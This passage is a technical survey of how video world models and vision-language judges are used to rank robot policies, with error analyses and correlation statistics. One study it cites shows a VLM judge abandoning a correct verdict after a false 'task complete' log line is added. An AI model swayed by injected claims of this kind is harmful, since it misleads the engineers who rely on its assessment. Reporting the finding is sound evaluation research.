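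Prompts also differ in how they treat flaws in the generated video. *Scalable Policy Evaluation with Video World Models* (Tseng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of success and failure criteria for each task. For one real-robot task, a rollout fails if the eggplant moves without contact, changes shape or turns into a carrot. The more lenient prompt in *World-Gymnast* (2026) tells GPT-4o that a video model made the frames, so they may contain artifacts. The strict prompt counts some of the world model's mistakes as policy failures, while the lenient one may lead the judge to accept hallucinated successes.

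*Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by requiring the VLM to identify how the outcome came about before judging whether the task succeeded. The VLM chooses from a list of causes that includes the robot grasping the object, the object teleporting and the object vanishing. Since a VLM generates its answer in order, the verdict can build on the chosen cause instead of depending only on the last frame.

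Extra information can make a judge worse. *MiraBench* (2026) doesn't show its judge the real recording, because doing so led the judge to favour videos with matching arm poses, even if a different movement also completed the task. In an example from *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026), a VLM recognised from the frames that a robot's right arm had never grasped a pen, and correctly judged that the robot was losing progress. The VLM reversed its answer when the researchers added a false log line reporting that the task was complete.

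### Scoring progress

A yes-or-no verdict gives the same result to a robot that drops the bar just above the pocket and one that never moves. It also penalizes a policy when the world model breaks down late in the rollout, for example when an object disappears after the robot has picked it up. Jeon and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o score progress from 0 to 5, so the policy gets credit for what it did before the video went wrong. They prompt GPT-4o to look for world-model errors in the wrist camera's view, where they mostly appear, and to judge progress from the two fixed cameras.

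Ranking eight policies by progress scores gave a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.970 with a leaderboard from real robots, compared with 0.922 for yes-or-no verdicts. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical. With eight policies, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation by about 0.024, so the difference amounts to roughly two swaps. However, progress scores give partial credit, which can favour a policy that starts well but rarely finishes.

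### Training a scorer on labelled video

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM, on rollouts that people had scored. Their judge takes 15 to 32 frames from three camera views and returns a score from 0 to 3 with a written rationale. The rationale is much longer than the score, so ordinary training would mostly teach the model to write rationales. Ma and colleagues therefore gave the score a weight of 8 in training and the words of the rationale much lower weights.

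The scores measure the quality of the world model, not the policy. A 3 means the rollout ended the same way as the real trial and the video quality was good. A 2 means it ended the same way but the video quality was poor. A 1 or a 0 means it ended differently. On more than 5,000 generated videos, the judge matched the human score exactly 87.8% of the time and came within one level 99.2% of the time. Its quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large errors more heavily, was 0.73.

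Ma and colleagues overstate this agreement by calling it near-perfect, since a kappa of 0.73 is usually described as substantial. Exact agreement can be high simply because most videos have the same score, which kappa corrects for. The 99.2% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a one-level error between 1 and 2 changes whether the rollout's outcome counts as right or wrong.

*Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models* (Hendriksen, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) presents UNIVERSE, a judge trained to evaluate video-game rollouts. It takes eight frames and a question about which character the player controls or what that character is doing, and answers in words. This checks whether the rollout follows the actions it was given and keeps its characters consistent, but not whether anyone achieved a goal.

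Off-the-shelf VLMs did badly at this, scoring at most 29.7% on the action questions and 17.2% on the character questions. Hendriksen and colleagues then trained only the layer that connects the VLM's image network to its language network, which is 0.07% of the parameters. The resulting judge beat all their other versions on actions and came third on characters. With two frames per clip, accuracy on multiple-choice action questions rose from 66% to 84% when the frames were spread across the clip instead of being the first two.

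Other trained scorers also do well on video like their training data. Li, Fang and colleagues collected 67,000 human labels for *WorldModelBench* and trained a small judge to spot violations such as objects changing size. Its error was 9.9% lower than GPT-4o's. The judge in *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) ranked pairs of robot videos the same way people did 87.6% of the time, though all the pairs came from only 50 videos. Driving researchers also train scorers, such as ReSim's Video2Reward, which turns a predicted video into a reward.

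The advantage of training a judge for the task can disappear on unfamiliar data. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The five judges trained to detect robot failures all did worse than every general-purpose VLM except the smallest. Wherever a direct comparison was possible, they also did worse than the models they were trained from. A laboratory that trains its own judge therefore needs to retest it after changing the robot, the cameras or the world model.

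### Comparing two futures directly

A pairwise judge sees both videos at once. *R2S-Eval* pairs videos of two policies doing the same task from the same starting scene, removes the policies' names and assigns the videos at random to positions A and B. The VLM first describes the evidence in each video and then chooses between them. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns many such choices into a ranking. It gives each policy $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that

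$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

For example, a difference in strength of 0.85 means the stronger policy wins about 70% of its comparisons against the weaker one. The fitted strengths are those that best explain all the choices together.

The order of the two videos can affect the verdict, so *R2S-Eval* randomizes it. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) has the VLM judge each pair in both orders and combines the results. It also instructs the VLM to analyse video B before video A, and to declare a tie only when both robots have made equal progress.

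Pairwise comparison is most useful when separate scores often tie. Suppose one policy succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%, independently of each other. Even a perfect yes-or-no judge would give both policies the same verdict in half the pairs. A pairwise judge can still detect that one robot came closer to the goal.

Finer scores don't necessarily solve this, because judges tend to use the ends of the scale. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two language models on written descriptions of a craft trying to land. Both models were more accurate when they compared descriptions than when they scored them separately, and the gap was wider for the stronger model. When scoring, the stronger model gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so half of the pairs tied. When it ranked the descriptions instead, only 2.7% of pairs tied. *GenArena* (2026) found the same advantage for pairwise judging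 of generated images and video. A general 8-billion-parameter VLM that compared pairs of videos beat VisionReward, a specialized model that scores one video at a time.

Scoring each video separately is better when engineers need to know how often a policy succeeds. Bradley–Terry strengths only rate policies relative to each other, so the top policy may still fail most of the time. A judge asked which video is better can also favor smoother or tidier motion, and might choose a smooth failure over a clumsy success. When a world model generates the videos, the judge may also prefer whichever has fewer artifacts.

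### Using the world model's own uncertainty

Vista, the 2024 driving model, can produce a score without a separate judge. It predicts the result of the same action several times, each time from different random noise, and measures how much the predictions vary. The reward is

$$r = e^{-\bar v},$$

where $\bar v$ is the variance across the predictions, averaged over the video. If all the predictions agree, the reward is 1, and it falls as they diverge. The idea is that the model has mostly seen competent driving, so it should be less certain about the results of bad actions. A related method, VIPER, scores a video by its likelihood under a video prediction model.

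Both methods measure how predictable the future is, not how good it is. A car heading straight for a wall has a very predictable future, while a car being driven carefully through a busy junction does not.

Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues, in *RELACS*, tested whether this matters in practice. They trained their own scorer in a driving simulator, on video that included deliberate mistakes such as failing to brake. From a video segment, it predicts quantities such as the penalty for traffic infractions and the distance covered. They then scored real driving videos from YouTube with all three methods:

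| Scoring method | Expert driving | Near crash | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| VIPER | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| RELACS | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Vista's average reward barely changed between expert driving and a crash. Its rank correlation with driving quality was 0.15, compared with 0.66 for RELACS. On the simulator's own test set, the correlations were 0.08 for Vista and 0.80 for RELACS. These results combine many scenes, so Vista's reward might still rank several actions correctly within a single scene. But they are strong evidence against using it to compare driving across different situations. Low variance may still be useful as a sign that a situation is similar to the world model's training data.

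### How often judges are wrong

A yes-or-no judge has a hit rate $t$, the share of successes it passes, and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of failures it passes. Quevedo and colleagues measured both for GPT-4o before using it on generated rollouts. On videos from LIBERO, a robot simulator, it passed 95% of the successes and none of the failures. On real videos from Google's RT-1 robots, it passed 81% of the successes. Navasardyan and colleagues give its balanced accuracy on the RT-1 videos as 0.89. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on successes and on failures, so this implies that GPT-4o passed about 3% of the failures.

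An earlier version of the judge saw only the first and last frames, and its accuracy on LIBERO's four groups of tasks ranged from 0.59 to 0.83. Showing it more of the video made a significant difference.

The RT-1 result doesn't carry over to other robots and tasks. In FailBench, GPT-4o averaged 0.69, where guessing would score 0.50. It ranged from 0.54 on assembly tasks to 0.85 on one set of deliberately staged mistakes. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Newer VLMs may do better, but they would have to improve at judging contact. The judges tested did well when success depended on which object had moved, but scored close to chance when it depended on contact. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly, where a peg may stop just short of its hole. The evidence there covers only a few dozen pixels, and the video doesn't show grip force.

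Simple remedies helped only a little. More reasoning didn't remove the errors, and a majority vote of the three best judges raised balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.78. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by 2.3 percentage points. The gain was 11 points on one set of simulated tasks with small objects in a wide view.

Judges also err in different directions. *OSCAR* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 real robot videos, half of them successes, showing it 32 frames from each. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 78 videos. It passed 66% of the successes and 10% of the failures, so it underestimated how often the robots succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, an open VLM, and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was ambiguous.

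Longer tasks are harder to judge. Tseng, Gu and colleagues measured the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on generated rollouts against human verdicts. It was 0.79 for lifting a cube, 0.71 for moving a can to another bin, 0.68 for placing a nut on a rod, and 0.66 for assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it. They trace some errors to frame sampling, because the VLM can't see a failure that occurs between two sampled frames. If a judge is given 32 frames of a 30-second rollout, nearly a second passes between frames, which is long enough for a bar to jump into the gripper. The VLM also sometimes considered what happened after the robot had finished, although it was prompted not to.

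### How judge errors change a ranking

Suppose a policy's true success rate is $p$. The judge passes a share $t$ of its successes and a share $f$ of its failures, so the reported success rate is

$$tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)p.$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a policy that succeeds 70% of the time gets a reported rate of 66%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time gets 50%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. As long as $t$ and $f$ are the same for every policy and $t$ is larger than $f$, judge errors multiply every gap by $t - f$ without changing the order.

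The measured error rates give the following results for the same two policies:

| Judge and test videos | $t$ | $f$ | 70% becomes | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, LIBERO simulator | 0.95 | 0.00 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o, real RT-1 robots | 0.81 | about 0.03 | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-5, real videos in *OSCAR* | 0.66 | 0.10 | 49% | 38% |

Smaller gaps require more rollouts to detect. The factor $t - f$ equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, which is 0.54 for the best judge in FailBench. The number of rollouts needed to detect a given difference grows roughly with $1/(t-f)^2$, so this judge needs about 3.4 times as many as a perfect one. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.60, the best result on assembly, needs 25 times as many. Rollouts in a world model take little enough compute that this may be acceptable.

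Errors that differ between policies are more serious, because more rollouts can't fix them. Suppose $f$ is 0.45 for the weaker policy and 0.1 for the stronger one, with $t = 0.9$ for both. The weaker policy's reported success rate is then $0.45 + 0.45 \times 0.5 = 67.5\%$, higher than the stronger policy's 66%. When the policies' true success rates are closer, a smaller difference in $f$ can reverse their ranking. If the true rates are 55% and 50%, the weaker policy ranks first once its $f$ exceeds 0.18.

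Such differences are plausible because policies fail in different ways. One policy may usually close its gripper just beside the object, while another barely moves. Since judges are poor at detecting contact, they are more likely to mistake the near miss for a success. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested how well VLMs could classify the outcomes of simulated rollouts, using 200 rollouts from each of three policies. Gemini 3.1 was right 63% of the time for one policy, but only 47% and 44% for the other two. Part of this gap may exist because the policies produced different mixes of outcomes. But Gemini also classified more than half of the rollouts in which the gripper touched nothing as attempted grasps, and that kind of error would favour some policies over others.

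The judge's errors don't always do much damage. Tseng, Gu and colleagues evaluated policies once with the VLM's verdicts on the generated rollouts and once with human verdicts. Replacing people with the VLM lowered the correlation with true success rates by 0.01 for lifting a cube and by 0.04 to 0.06 for the three harder tasks. A measure of how badly the policies were misranked hardly changed. The VLM was wrong in a fifth to a third of the cases but gave nearly the same ranking as people, at least for this set of policies.

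### Why generated video is harder to judge

Generated video can show physically impossible events. In one example from Tseng, Gu and colleagues, the gripper holds a can in one camera view, but the can is missing from the other, so a judge that relies on the first view will see a success. In another example, an eggplant appears in the gripper without a proper grasp. A judge can describe convincing final frames correctly and still be wrong about the policy, because the evidence that the robot didn't cause the outcome may appear only in earlier frames.

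VLMs are especially weak at judging whether contact between robots and objects is physically realistic. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-VL rate this for many world models and compared its ratings with human scores. The correlation was −0.11, so the ratings were useless for choosing a world model. The same VLM was much better at judging whether the rollout followed the instruction, with a correlation of 0.84, so a judge's accuracy on one question doesn't show that it will be accurate on another.

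The judge's accuracy also depends on image quality. Hendriksen and colleagues had people grade UNIVERSE's answers on 240 generated rollouts. Its accuracy was 75% for actions and 90% for characters on video from the larger of two world models, in the game environment that UNIVERSE had trained on. On real game footage, its accuracy on characters after training was above 97%, although by a stricter measure. Accuracy was markedly lower on video from the smaller world model, whose frames were only 128 pixels wide. Agreement between the human graders had a kappa of 0.73, so the answers were sometimes hard to grade even for people.

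Few studies test the same judge on matched real and generated videos. *OSCAR* and Quevedo et al. measured hit and false-alarm rates on real or simulator video, then applied the judge to generated rollouts. Ma et al. tested theirs on generated video but reported overall agreement instead of the separate error rates for each policy that the error formula requires. People could label a sample of generated rollouts from every policy to estimate these rates. With 50 labelled failures per policy, the standard errors for false-alarm rates of 0.45 and 0.10 would be about 0.07 and 0.04, small enough to distinguish the two. That sample would be too small to distinguish 0.10 from 0.15, a difference that could still reverse the ranking of two policies whose success rates are only a couple of points apart.

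## Do rankings from imagined trials match rankings from real ones?

Researchers check a world model's rankings by running the same policies on real robots and comparing the real success rates with the imagined ones. Most studies summarize the comparison in one or two numbers, and a high number can make the match look closer than it is.

### How researchers measure agreement

On a graph with real success rates along one axis and predicted rates along the other, each policy is a point. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points come to a straight line:

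$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(\hat p_i - \bar{\hat p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat p_i - \bar{\hat p})^2}},$$

where $p_i$ is policy $i$'s real success rate, $\hat p_i$ is its predicted rate and the bars mark averages over the policies. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and a value near 0 means that they show no linear trend. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so it depends only on their order.

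Many robotics papers add the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which comes from SIMPLER, a 2024 project that tested real-robot policies in a physics simulator. For $n$ policies,

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; |p_i - p_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[(\hat p_i < \hat p_j) \neq (p_i < p_j)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the world model ranks policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. Each policy therefore contributes the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy it was misordered with. An MMRV of 0 means a perfect ranking, and mistakes between nearly equal policies add little.

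Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time on the real robot, and the world model predicts 50%, 30% and 40%. The predictions rank the best policy first but reverse the other two, whose real success rates differ by 0.1. The first policy contributes 0 and the others contribute 0.1 each, so the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 0.2/3, or 0.067. The Pearson correlation is 0.65 and the Spearman correlation is 0.5.

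If the model had predicted 20% for the third policy, every prediction would be 30 points too low, yet both correlations would be 1 and the MMRV would be 0. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* points out that underestimating every policy by the same amount doesn't change their order. A model that predicts half of every true success rate also has a Pearson correlation of 1, so the Pearson correlation can't be a measure of absolute calibration, although Tseng, Hussein and colleagues describe it as one.

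The measures can also conflict. In a simulated cube-lifting task, Tseng, Gu and colleagues trained one world model on human demonstrations plus recordings of policies running, and another on the demonstrations alone. The Pearson correlation was similar for both, at 0.88 and 0.86, but the MMRV was 0.015 for the first and 0.222 for the second. The second model's scores still followed the overall trend, but they misordered policies whose real success rates were far apart.

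### The Veo simulator

The Gemini Robotics Team compared eight versions of one VLA, Gemini Robotics On-Device, on five tasks, including the lunch-bag task. The 80 combinations of scene and instruction varied in the positions of the objects, the clutter on the table, the background and the wording of the instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language, and others were more or less specific about which object the robot should move and where.

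The world model ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted success rates rose roughly linearly with the real ones, but were lower. An engineer could use these results to choose a version, but not to estimate how often it will succeed.

The team then tested five of the versions on scenes unlike the training data. An image-editing model altered the overhead picture, and a second fine-tuned Veo model generated matching pictures for the other three cameras. Each edit introduced a coloured cloth behind the objects, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. To check the predictions, the team rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. With these tests included, the study used more than 1,600 real trials.

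For the policy version that did best in ordinary scenes, the world model predicted that the soft toys would reduce performance the least, the new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most. The real trials largely matched these predictions, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86. Both figures compare conditions for a single policy, so they are evidence that the model could order the changes by difficulty, but not that it could rank policies in the changed scenes.

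The team ranked the five versions separately under each kind of change. Predicted and real success rates correlated strongly, especially for backgrounds and soft toys. Every version had a low success rate with unfamiliar objects, which made the versions hard to tell apart. The generated videos showed one reason for the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the best version reached for a banana, which had appeared in its training data.

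### Results from other systems

Several groups have made similar comparisons with smaller models and other robots. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested VLAs from a single real starting frame and used a VLM as the judge. It reports that success rates in the world model correlate highly with real ones, and that the model preserves the order of different policy versions, sizes and training checkpoints. The first version of the project used the LIBERO simulator as the reference, and the world model overrated noisy policies but kept their order.

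*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared four different policies on a two-armed robot, using more than 1,000 real trials. Its world model receives the written instruction and the internal features from which the policy computes its actions, rather than the actions themselves. This produced a Pearson correlation of 0.94 between imagined and real results, whereas two other ways of encoding the actions produced −0.86 and −0.33. Tseng, Gu and colleagues object that the method needs access to each policy's action decoder, which makes it harder to apply to new policies. The written instruction may also be a weakness, because it gives the video model information about what success should look like.

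The main comparisons with real robots are as follows:

| System | Policies | Tasks | Real reference | Judge of imagined trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo simulator | 8 | 5 | 80 scene–instruction pairs | People | Accurate ranking, success rates too low |
| WorldEval | 4 | 5 | 40 trials per task | Gemini 2.0 | Pearson 0.94 |
| Tseng, Gu and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 20 trials per policy and task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pearson 0.69, MMRV 0.17 |
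| Ctrl-World | 3 | 7 kinds | Trials from matching starts | People | Tracks instruction following, success rates too low |
| SC3-Eval | 7 | 2 | 36 or 37 trials per policy | People, unaware of the source | Pearson 0.93, MMRV 0.12 |
| RoboWorld | 8 | Many | RoboArena leaderboard | GPT-4o | Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970 |

For Ctrl-World, Guo and colleagues scored whether the robot followed the instruction and whether it succeeded. The world model's results matched reality much better for instruction following than for success. The model was imprecise about collisions, rotations and objects sliding away. Real policies also tended to retry after a failed grasp, and the model sometimes failed to capture this, which would lower the predicted success rates.

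RoboWorld has the highest correlation and the most varied real-world reference, RoboArena. RoboArena is the largest real-world benchmark for DROID, a standard robot setup that many laboratories use, and covers a wide range of tasks and environments. Jeon and colleagues ran the eight openly available policies in the world model, starting from the first camera images of RoboArena's real episodes, and compared the scores with the February 2026 public leaderboard. Agreement improved as they added trials, which they attribute to the greater variety of scenes and tasks.

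RoboWorld's judge, GPT-4o, often scored rollouts too high. On about 100 rollouts that people also scored, its average was roughly one point higher than theirs on a 0-to-5 scale, and it sometimes reported success when almost nothing in the scene had moved.

Agreement with the leaderboard also depended on the judge and the scoring method. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4o, the Pearson correlation was 0.944. When GPT-4o also used the wrist camera to judge success, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.862. Jeon and colleagues compared these scoring methods on the same eight policies and leaderboard, and they recommend the one that agreed best. Its agreement on new policies may therefore be somewhat lower.

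*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, by Jeon, Ye and colleagues, calls RoboWorld "WorldArena" in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML. The authors, training method and both correlations are the same, but the number of rollouts is 4,188 instead of 4,186. Hou and colleagues use the name WorldArena for an unrelated benchmark of world models by Shang and colleagues.

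### Few policies and wide gaps

RoboWorld's 4,186 rollouts yield only eight data points, one per policy. More rollouts would make each point more precise but wouldn't show how the model would rank a ninth policy. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.989 over eight policies runs from about 0.94 to 0.998, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. For a correlation of 0.94 over four policies, the interval runs from about −0.2 to nearly 1.

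With only four policies, a high correlation can arise by chance. If the predicted and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, and one comparison in 20 would give a value above 0.9. The −0.86 for one of the rival encodings in *WorldEval* may therefore mean that the encoding systematically ranked the policies backwards, or it may be due to chance. With three policies, as in the Ctrl-World study, a random guess gets the whole order right one time in six.

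Li and colleagues report Pearson correlations of 0.96, 0.89 and 0.98 on three separate tasks. This is somewhat better evidence than a single correlation, because three high values are less likely to be luck than one. But the three results aren't fully independent, since each task tests the same four policies and a policy that is weak at one task is often weak at the others.

Some studies get more data points by splitting each policy's results, which changes what the correlation measures. Tseng, Hussein and colleagues gave each of seven policies three success rates, for following the instruction, lifting the objects and placing them, and computed a correlation of 0.929 over all 21 points. These steps differ greatly in difficulty, with real rates averaging 80% for following instructions, 50% for lifting and 23% for placing. A world model that predicted these same three averages for every policy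 would reach a correlation of 0.76 with the published real rates, but it couldn't rank any two policies.

*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) deals with this problem by reporting two sets of correlations. It ran three policies on 17 WorldGym tasks inside five world models and compared the results with published real success rates. The correlation across a single policy's 17 tasks shows whether a world model predicts which tasks are harder for that policy. The correlation across all 51 combinations of policy and task also reflects differences between policies, but it doesn't directly test their ranking. That would require comparing the policies with each other on each task, or comparing their averages.

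Wide gaps between policies make a high correlation easier to get. Consider two strong policies and two weak ones:

| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.99 even though the model reversed both close pairs. The Spearman correlation is only 0.6. The MMRV is 0.02, which correctly reflects how little an engineer would lose by choosing B over A. But the high Pearson correlation doesn't show that the model can tell whether a small change to A made it better or worse. Engineers often need to make this kind of comparison during development, between versions of one policy that differ by a few points.

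Some of the comparisons in these studies were easy. In *WorldEval*, the newer policies DexVLA and π0 did well on the real robot, while OpenVLA did poorly. On simple tasks, Li and colleagues could even rank the policies without judging whether the robot succeeded. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. FID does not directly measure task completion, so its success suggests that these policies differed in obvious ways. It worked less well for clearing a table, which involved a more complex scene.

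In an experiment with RoboWorld, Jeon and colleagues edited the starting images to show places such as spacecraft interiors, mine tunnels and an underwater station, then ran the policies again. The scores still had a Pearson correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. They present this as evidence that the method could test policies for places where real trials are impractical. But nobody ran the robots in those places, so the experiment shows only that the predicted ranking stayed nearly the same. If the policies would rank differently in a real mine tunnel, predicting that ranking correctly would lower the correlation.

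A world model can also rank policies accurately while getting many individual trials wrong. Tseng, Hussein and colleagues sorted every trial into four categories: failure to follow the instruction, failure to lift an object, failure to place one, and no failure. They compared each real trial with an imagined one that began from the same scene. Averaged over the four categories, the outcomes matched 56% of the time. When the real trial had no failure, the imagined one also had none in 53% of cases. Placing failures matched in only 31% of cases.

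These figures are better than those of all three rival world models, whose averages ranged from 36% to 45%. Some mismatches are unavoidable, because a policy with any randomness can succeed once and fail the next time from the same start. Repeating the real trials would show how often their outcomes agree with each other, and the fair test is to compare the world model with that rate. Even so, a correlation above 0.9 is no reason to trust the outcome of a single rollout.

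### Noisy real scores

The real success rates are estimates too. Their errors lower the correlation that even a perfect world model could reach, and they can make the "true" ranking wrong. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), for instance, used five real rollouts for each task and policy. If each rollout were scored only as a success or failure, the standard error for a policy with a 50% success rate on a task would be about 22 percentage points. The study scores partial progress instead, which should reduce the noise, but five rollouts are still very few.

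Such noise partly explains the low Pearson correlation of 0.69 in the study by Tseng, Gu and colleagues. They tested OpenVLA and two sizes of an older open policy, Octo, at lifting an eggplant, a pot, a carrot and a cup. In 80 real trials each, OpenVLA succeeded 50% of the time, Octo-Base 22.5% and Octo-Small about 19%. The standard error of the difference between the two Octo policies is about six points, larger than the difference itself, so a world model that ranked Octo-Small above Octo-Base would score worse even though it might be right.

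The real success rates for the 12 combinations of policy and task come from 20 trials each, and chance accounts for an estimated 28% of the variation among them. Even a world model that predicted every true success rate exactly would therefore be expected to correlate at only about 0.85 with the measured rates. Compared with that, a correlation of 0.69 is moderately good, but it is clearly worse than the best results from later systems.

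If a person scores the real trials and a VLM scores the imagined ones, part of the disagreement may come from the scorers. Tseng, Hussein and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all the videos to the same trained annotators, at the same resolution and in random order, without saying which were real. Annotators could still recognise some generated videos by their flaws, so the blinding was probably imperfect.

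These comparisons rarely account for uncertainty about the world model itself. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* reports uncertainty from the choice of tasks for one trained copy of each model. This doesn't include how the ranking could change if the same model were trained again from a different random start.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Most of these tests stay fairly close to what the world model saw in training. SC3-Eval trained on table clearing in a single workspace, and it did best when it evaluated policies on that same task. Swapping the two bins was enough to remove most of its advantage in correlation:

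| World model | Pearson, familiar task | Pearson, swapped bins | MMRV, familiar task | MMRV, swapped bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC3-Eval | 0.984 | 0.870 | 0.022 | 0.171 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 0.897 | 0.871 | 0.090 | 0.195 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.871 | 0.832 | 0.191 | 0.179 |
| IRASim | 0.730 | 0.663 | 0.188 | 0.364 |

SC3-Eval's MMRV rose nearly eightfold from the familiar task to the unfamiliar one, while Ctrl-World's hardly changed. The advantage of SC3-Eval's training therefore seems to depend at least partly on the task. Some of the change may also come from the policies, because four policies did the familiar task and three different ones did the unfamiliar task.

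Training the world model on recordings from the laboratory where the robot is tested also improves agreement. Tseng, Gu and colleagues had copied the robot setup from Bridge, a public collection of robot recordings, but inevitably could not match it exactly. Adding 300 recordings from their own laboratory to the training data raised the correlation between imagined and real success rates from 0.61 to 0.69. A laboratory that adopts a published world model will therefore probably see weaker agreement than the model's paper reports, unless it adds some recordings of its own.

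RoboWorld and Ctrl-World give some reason for optimism, because both were trained on DROID recordings and then handled scenes from other places. Ctrl-World's rankings in its new workspace cover only three policies. RoboWorld was tested on many more scenes, but all of them used the same type of robot arm as its training data.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that visits new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. The eight versions of one VLA in the Veo study probably move in similar ways and benefit or suffer from similar errors, which may not be true of a policy with a different architecture or training data. Ma and colleagues criticize earlier work more broadly for mostly demonstrating that world models can evaluate policies, without establishing which designs do it reliably.

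### Physics simulators as references and rivals

A physics simulator can replace the real robot as the reference. Researchers can then run as many reference trials as they need from the same starting scenes, which removes most of the noise. Tseng, Gu and colleagues tested eight policies on each of four simulated tasks, from 50 starting positions per policy. For lifting a cube, the Pearson correlation was 0.88 and the MMRV was 0.015. For the longest task, assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, the correlation was 0.83 and the MMRV was 0.217. The ranking was therefore much worse on the longer task than the small drop in correlation suggests.

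Such a test measures how well one simulator imitates another. The learned model trains on video from the physics simulator, which has simplified contacts and clean images, so good agreement doesn't show that the model would predict a real robot's behavior equally well. The test does expose errors that a single correlation can hide.

*GroundedDream* (2026) tested several checkpoints of a policy, both in world models and in a simulator, on two placement tasks and a longer task with a stove and a moka pot. Ctrl-World and a world model without GroundedDream's correction both overestimated success, especially for the weaker checkpoints. The study suggests that a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations still predicts success too often when a policy departs from them. Overrating the weaker checkpoints narrows the gaps between policies' scores, which makes the policies harder to tell apart.

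The same world model can underestimate success rates in one study and overestimate them in another. Guo and colleagues found that Ctrl-World predicted too few successes compared with their real robot, while *GroundedDream* found that it predicted too many compared with a simulator. *Persistent Robot World Models* also found that policies completed tasks more easily in both of its world models than in reality. An engineer therefore can't correct the predicted rates by adding a constant from another laboratory's study.

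Physics simulators are also the main alternative to world models for testing policies without a robot, and Li and colleagues compared the two directly. They used RoboTwin, a physics simulator that includes the same type of two-armed robot, and ran the same policies there on three tasks:

| Task | Pearson, WorldEval | Pearson, physics simulator | MMRV, WorldEval | MMRV, physics simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
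| Place a cup | 0.958 | 0.328 | 0.000 | 0.332 |
| Strike a block | 0.887 | 0.442 | 0.133 | 0.266 |
| Hand over a block | 0.980 | 0.465 | 0.000 | 0.187 |

WorldEval's world model agreed better with the real robot than the simulator did, on every task and by both measures. Li and colleagues used SIMPLER's techniques to make the simulator's images more realistic, but those images probably still differed from the real camera images that the policies had trained on. The world model had trained on 1,400 recordings from real robots. The result covers only this robot and these four policies, and it doesn't show how a physics simulator would perform if engineers had spent similar effort fitting its friction, motor delays and appearance to the same recordings.

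## Does the model show what bad or unusual actions would cause?

Policies under test make mistakes that rarely appear in a world model's training data, because most robot recordings show people completing the task. In the lunch-bag test, a weak policy might close the gripper two centimetres to the left of the bar. On a real table, the gripper would close on air or push the bar away, but the world model may show the bar rising because an object in the recordings almost always rises after a gripper closes near it. These hallucinated successes can distort a ranking because weak policies make more of these mistakes.

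### When recordings reveal the effect of an action

Recordings show the effect of an action if no hidden cause influenced both the action and the outcome, and if they include that action after similar histories. Successful demonstrations mainly fail the second condition because they include too little variety of actions. If every operator centres the gripper on the bar, the recordings contain no evidence about a grasp two centimetres to the left. The model still generates a video of that grasp, but the result depends on how the network generalizes from other scenes.

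Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove that a model can fit such data perfectly while ignoring the actions. They consider a simple predictor $f(x, a)$ that estimates the chance of success from a context $x$ and an action $a$. If each context appears with only one action, $a = \pi(x)$, then the predictor

$$h_f(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

never looks at the action, yet has exactly the same training loss as $f$.

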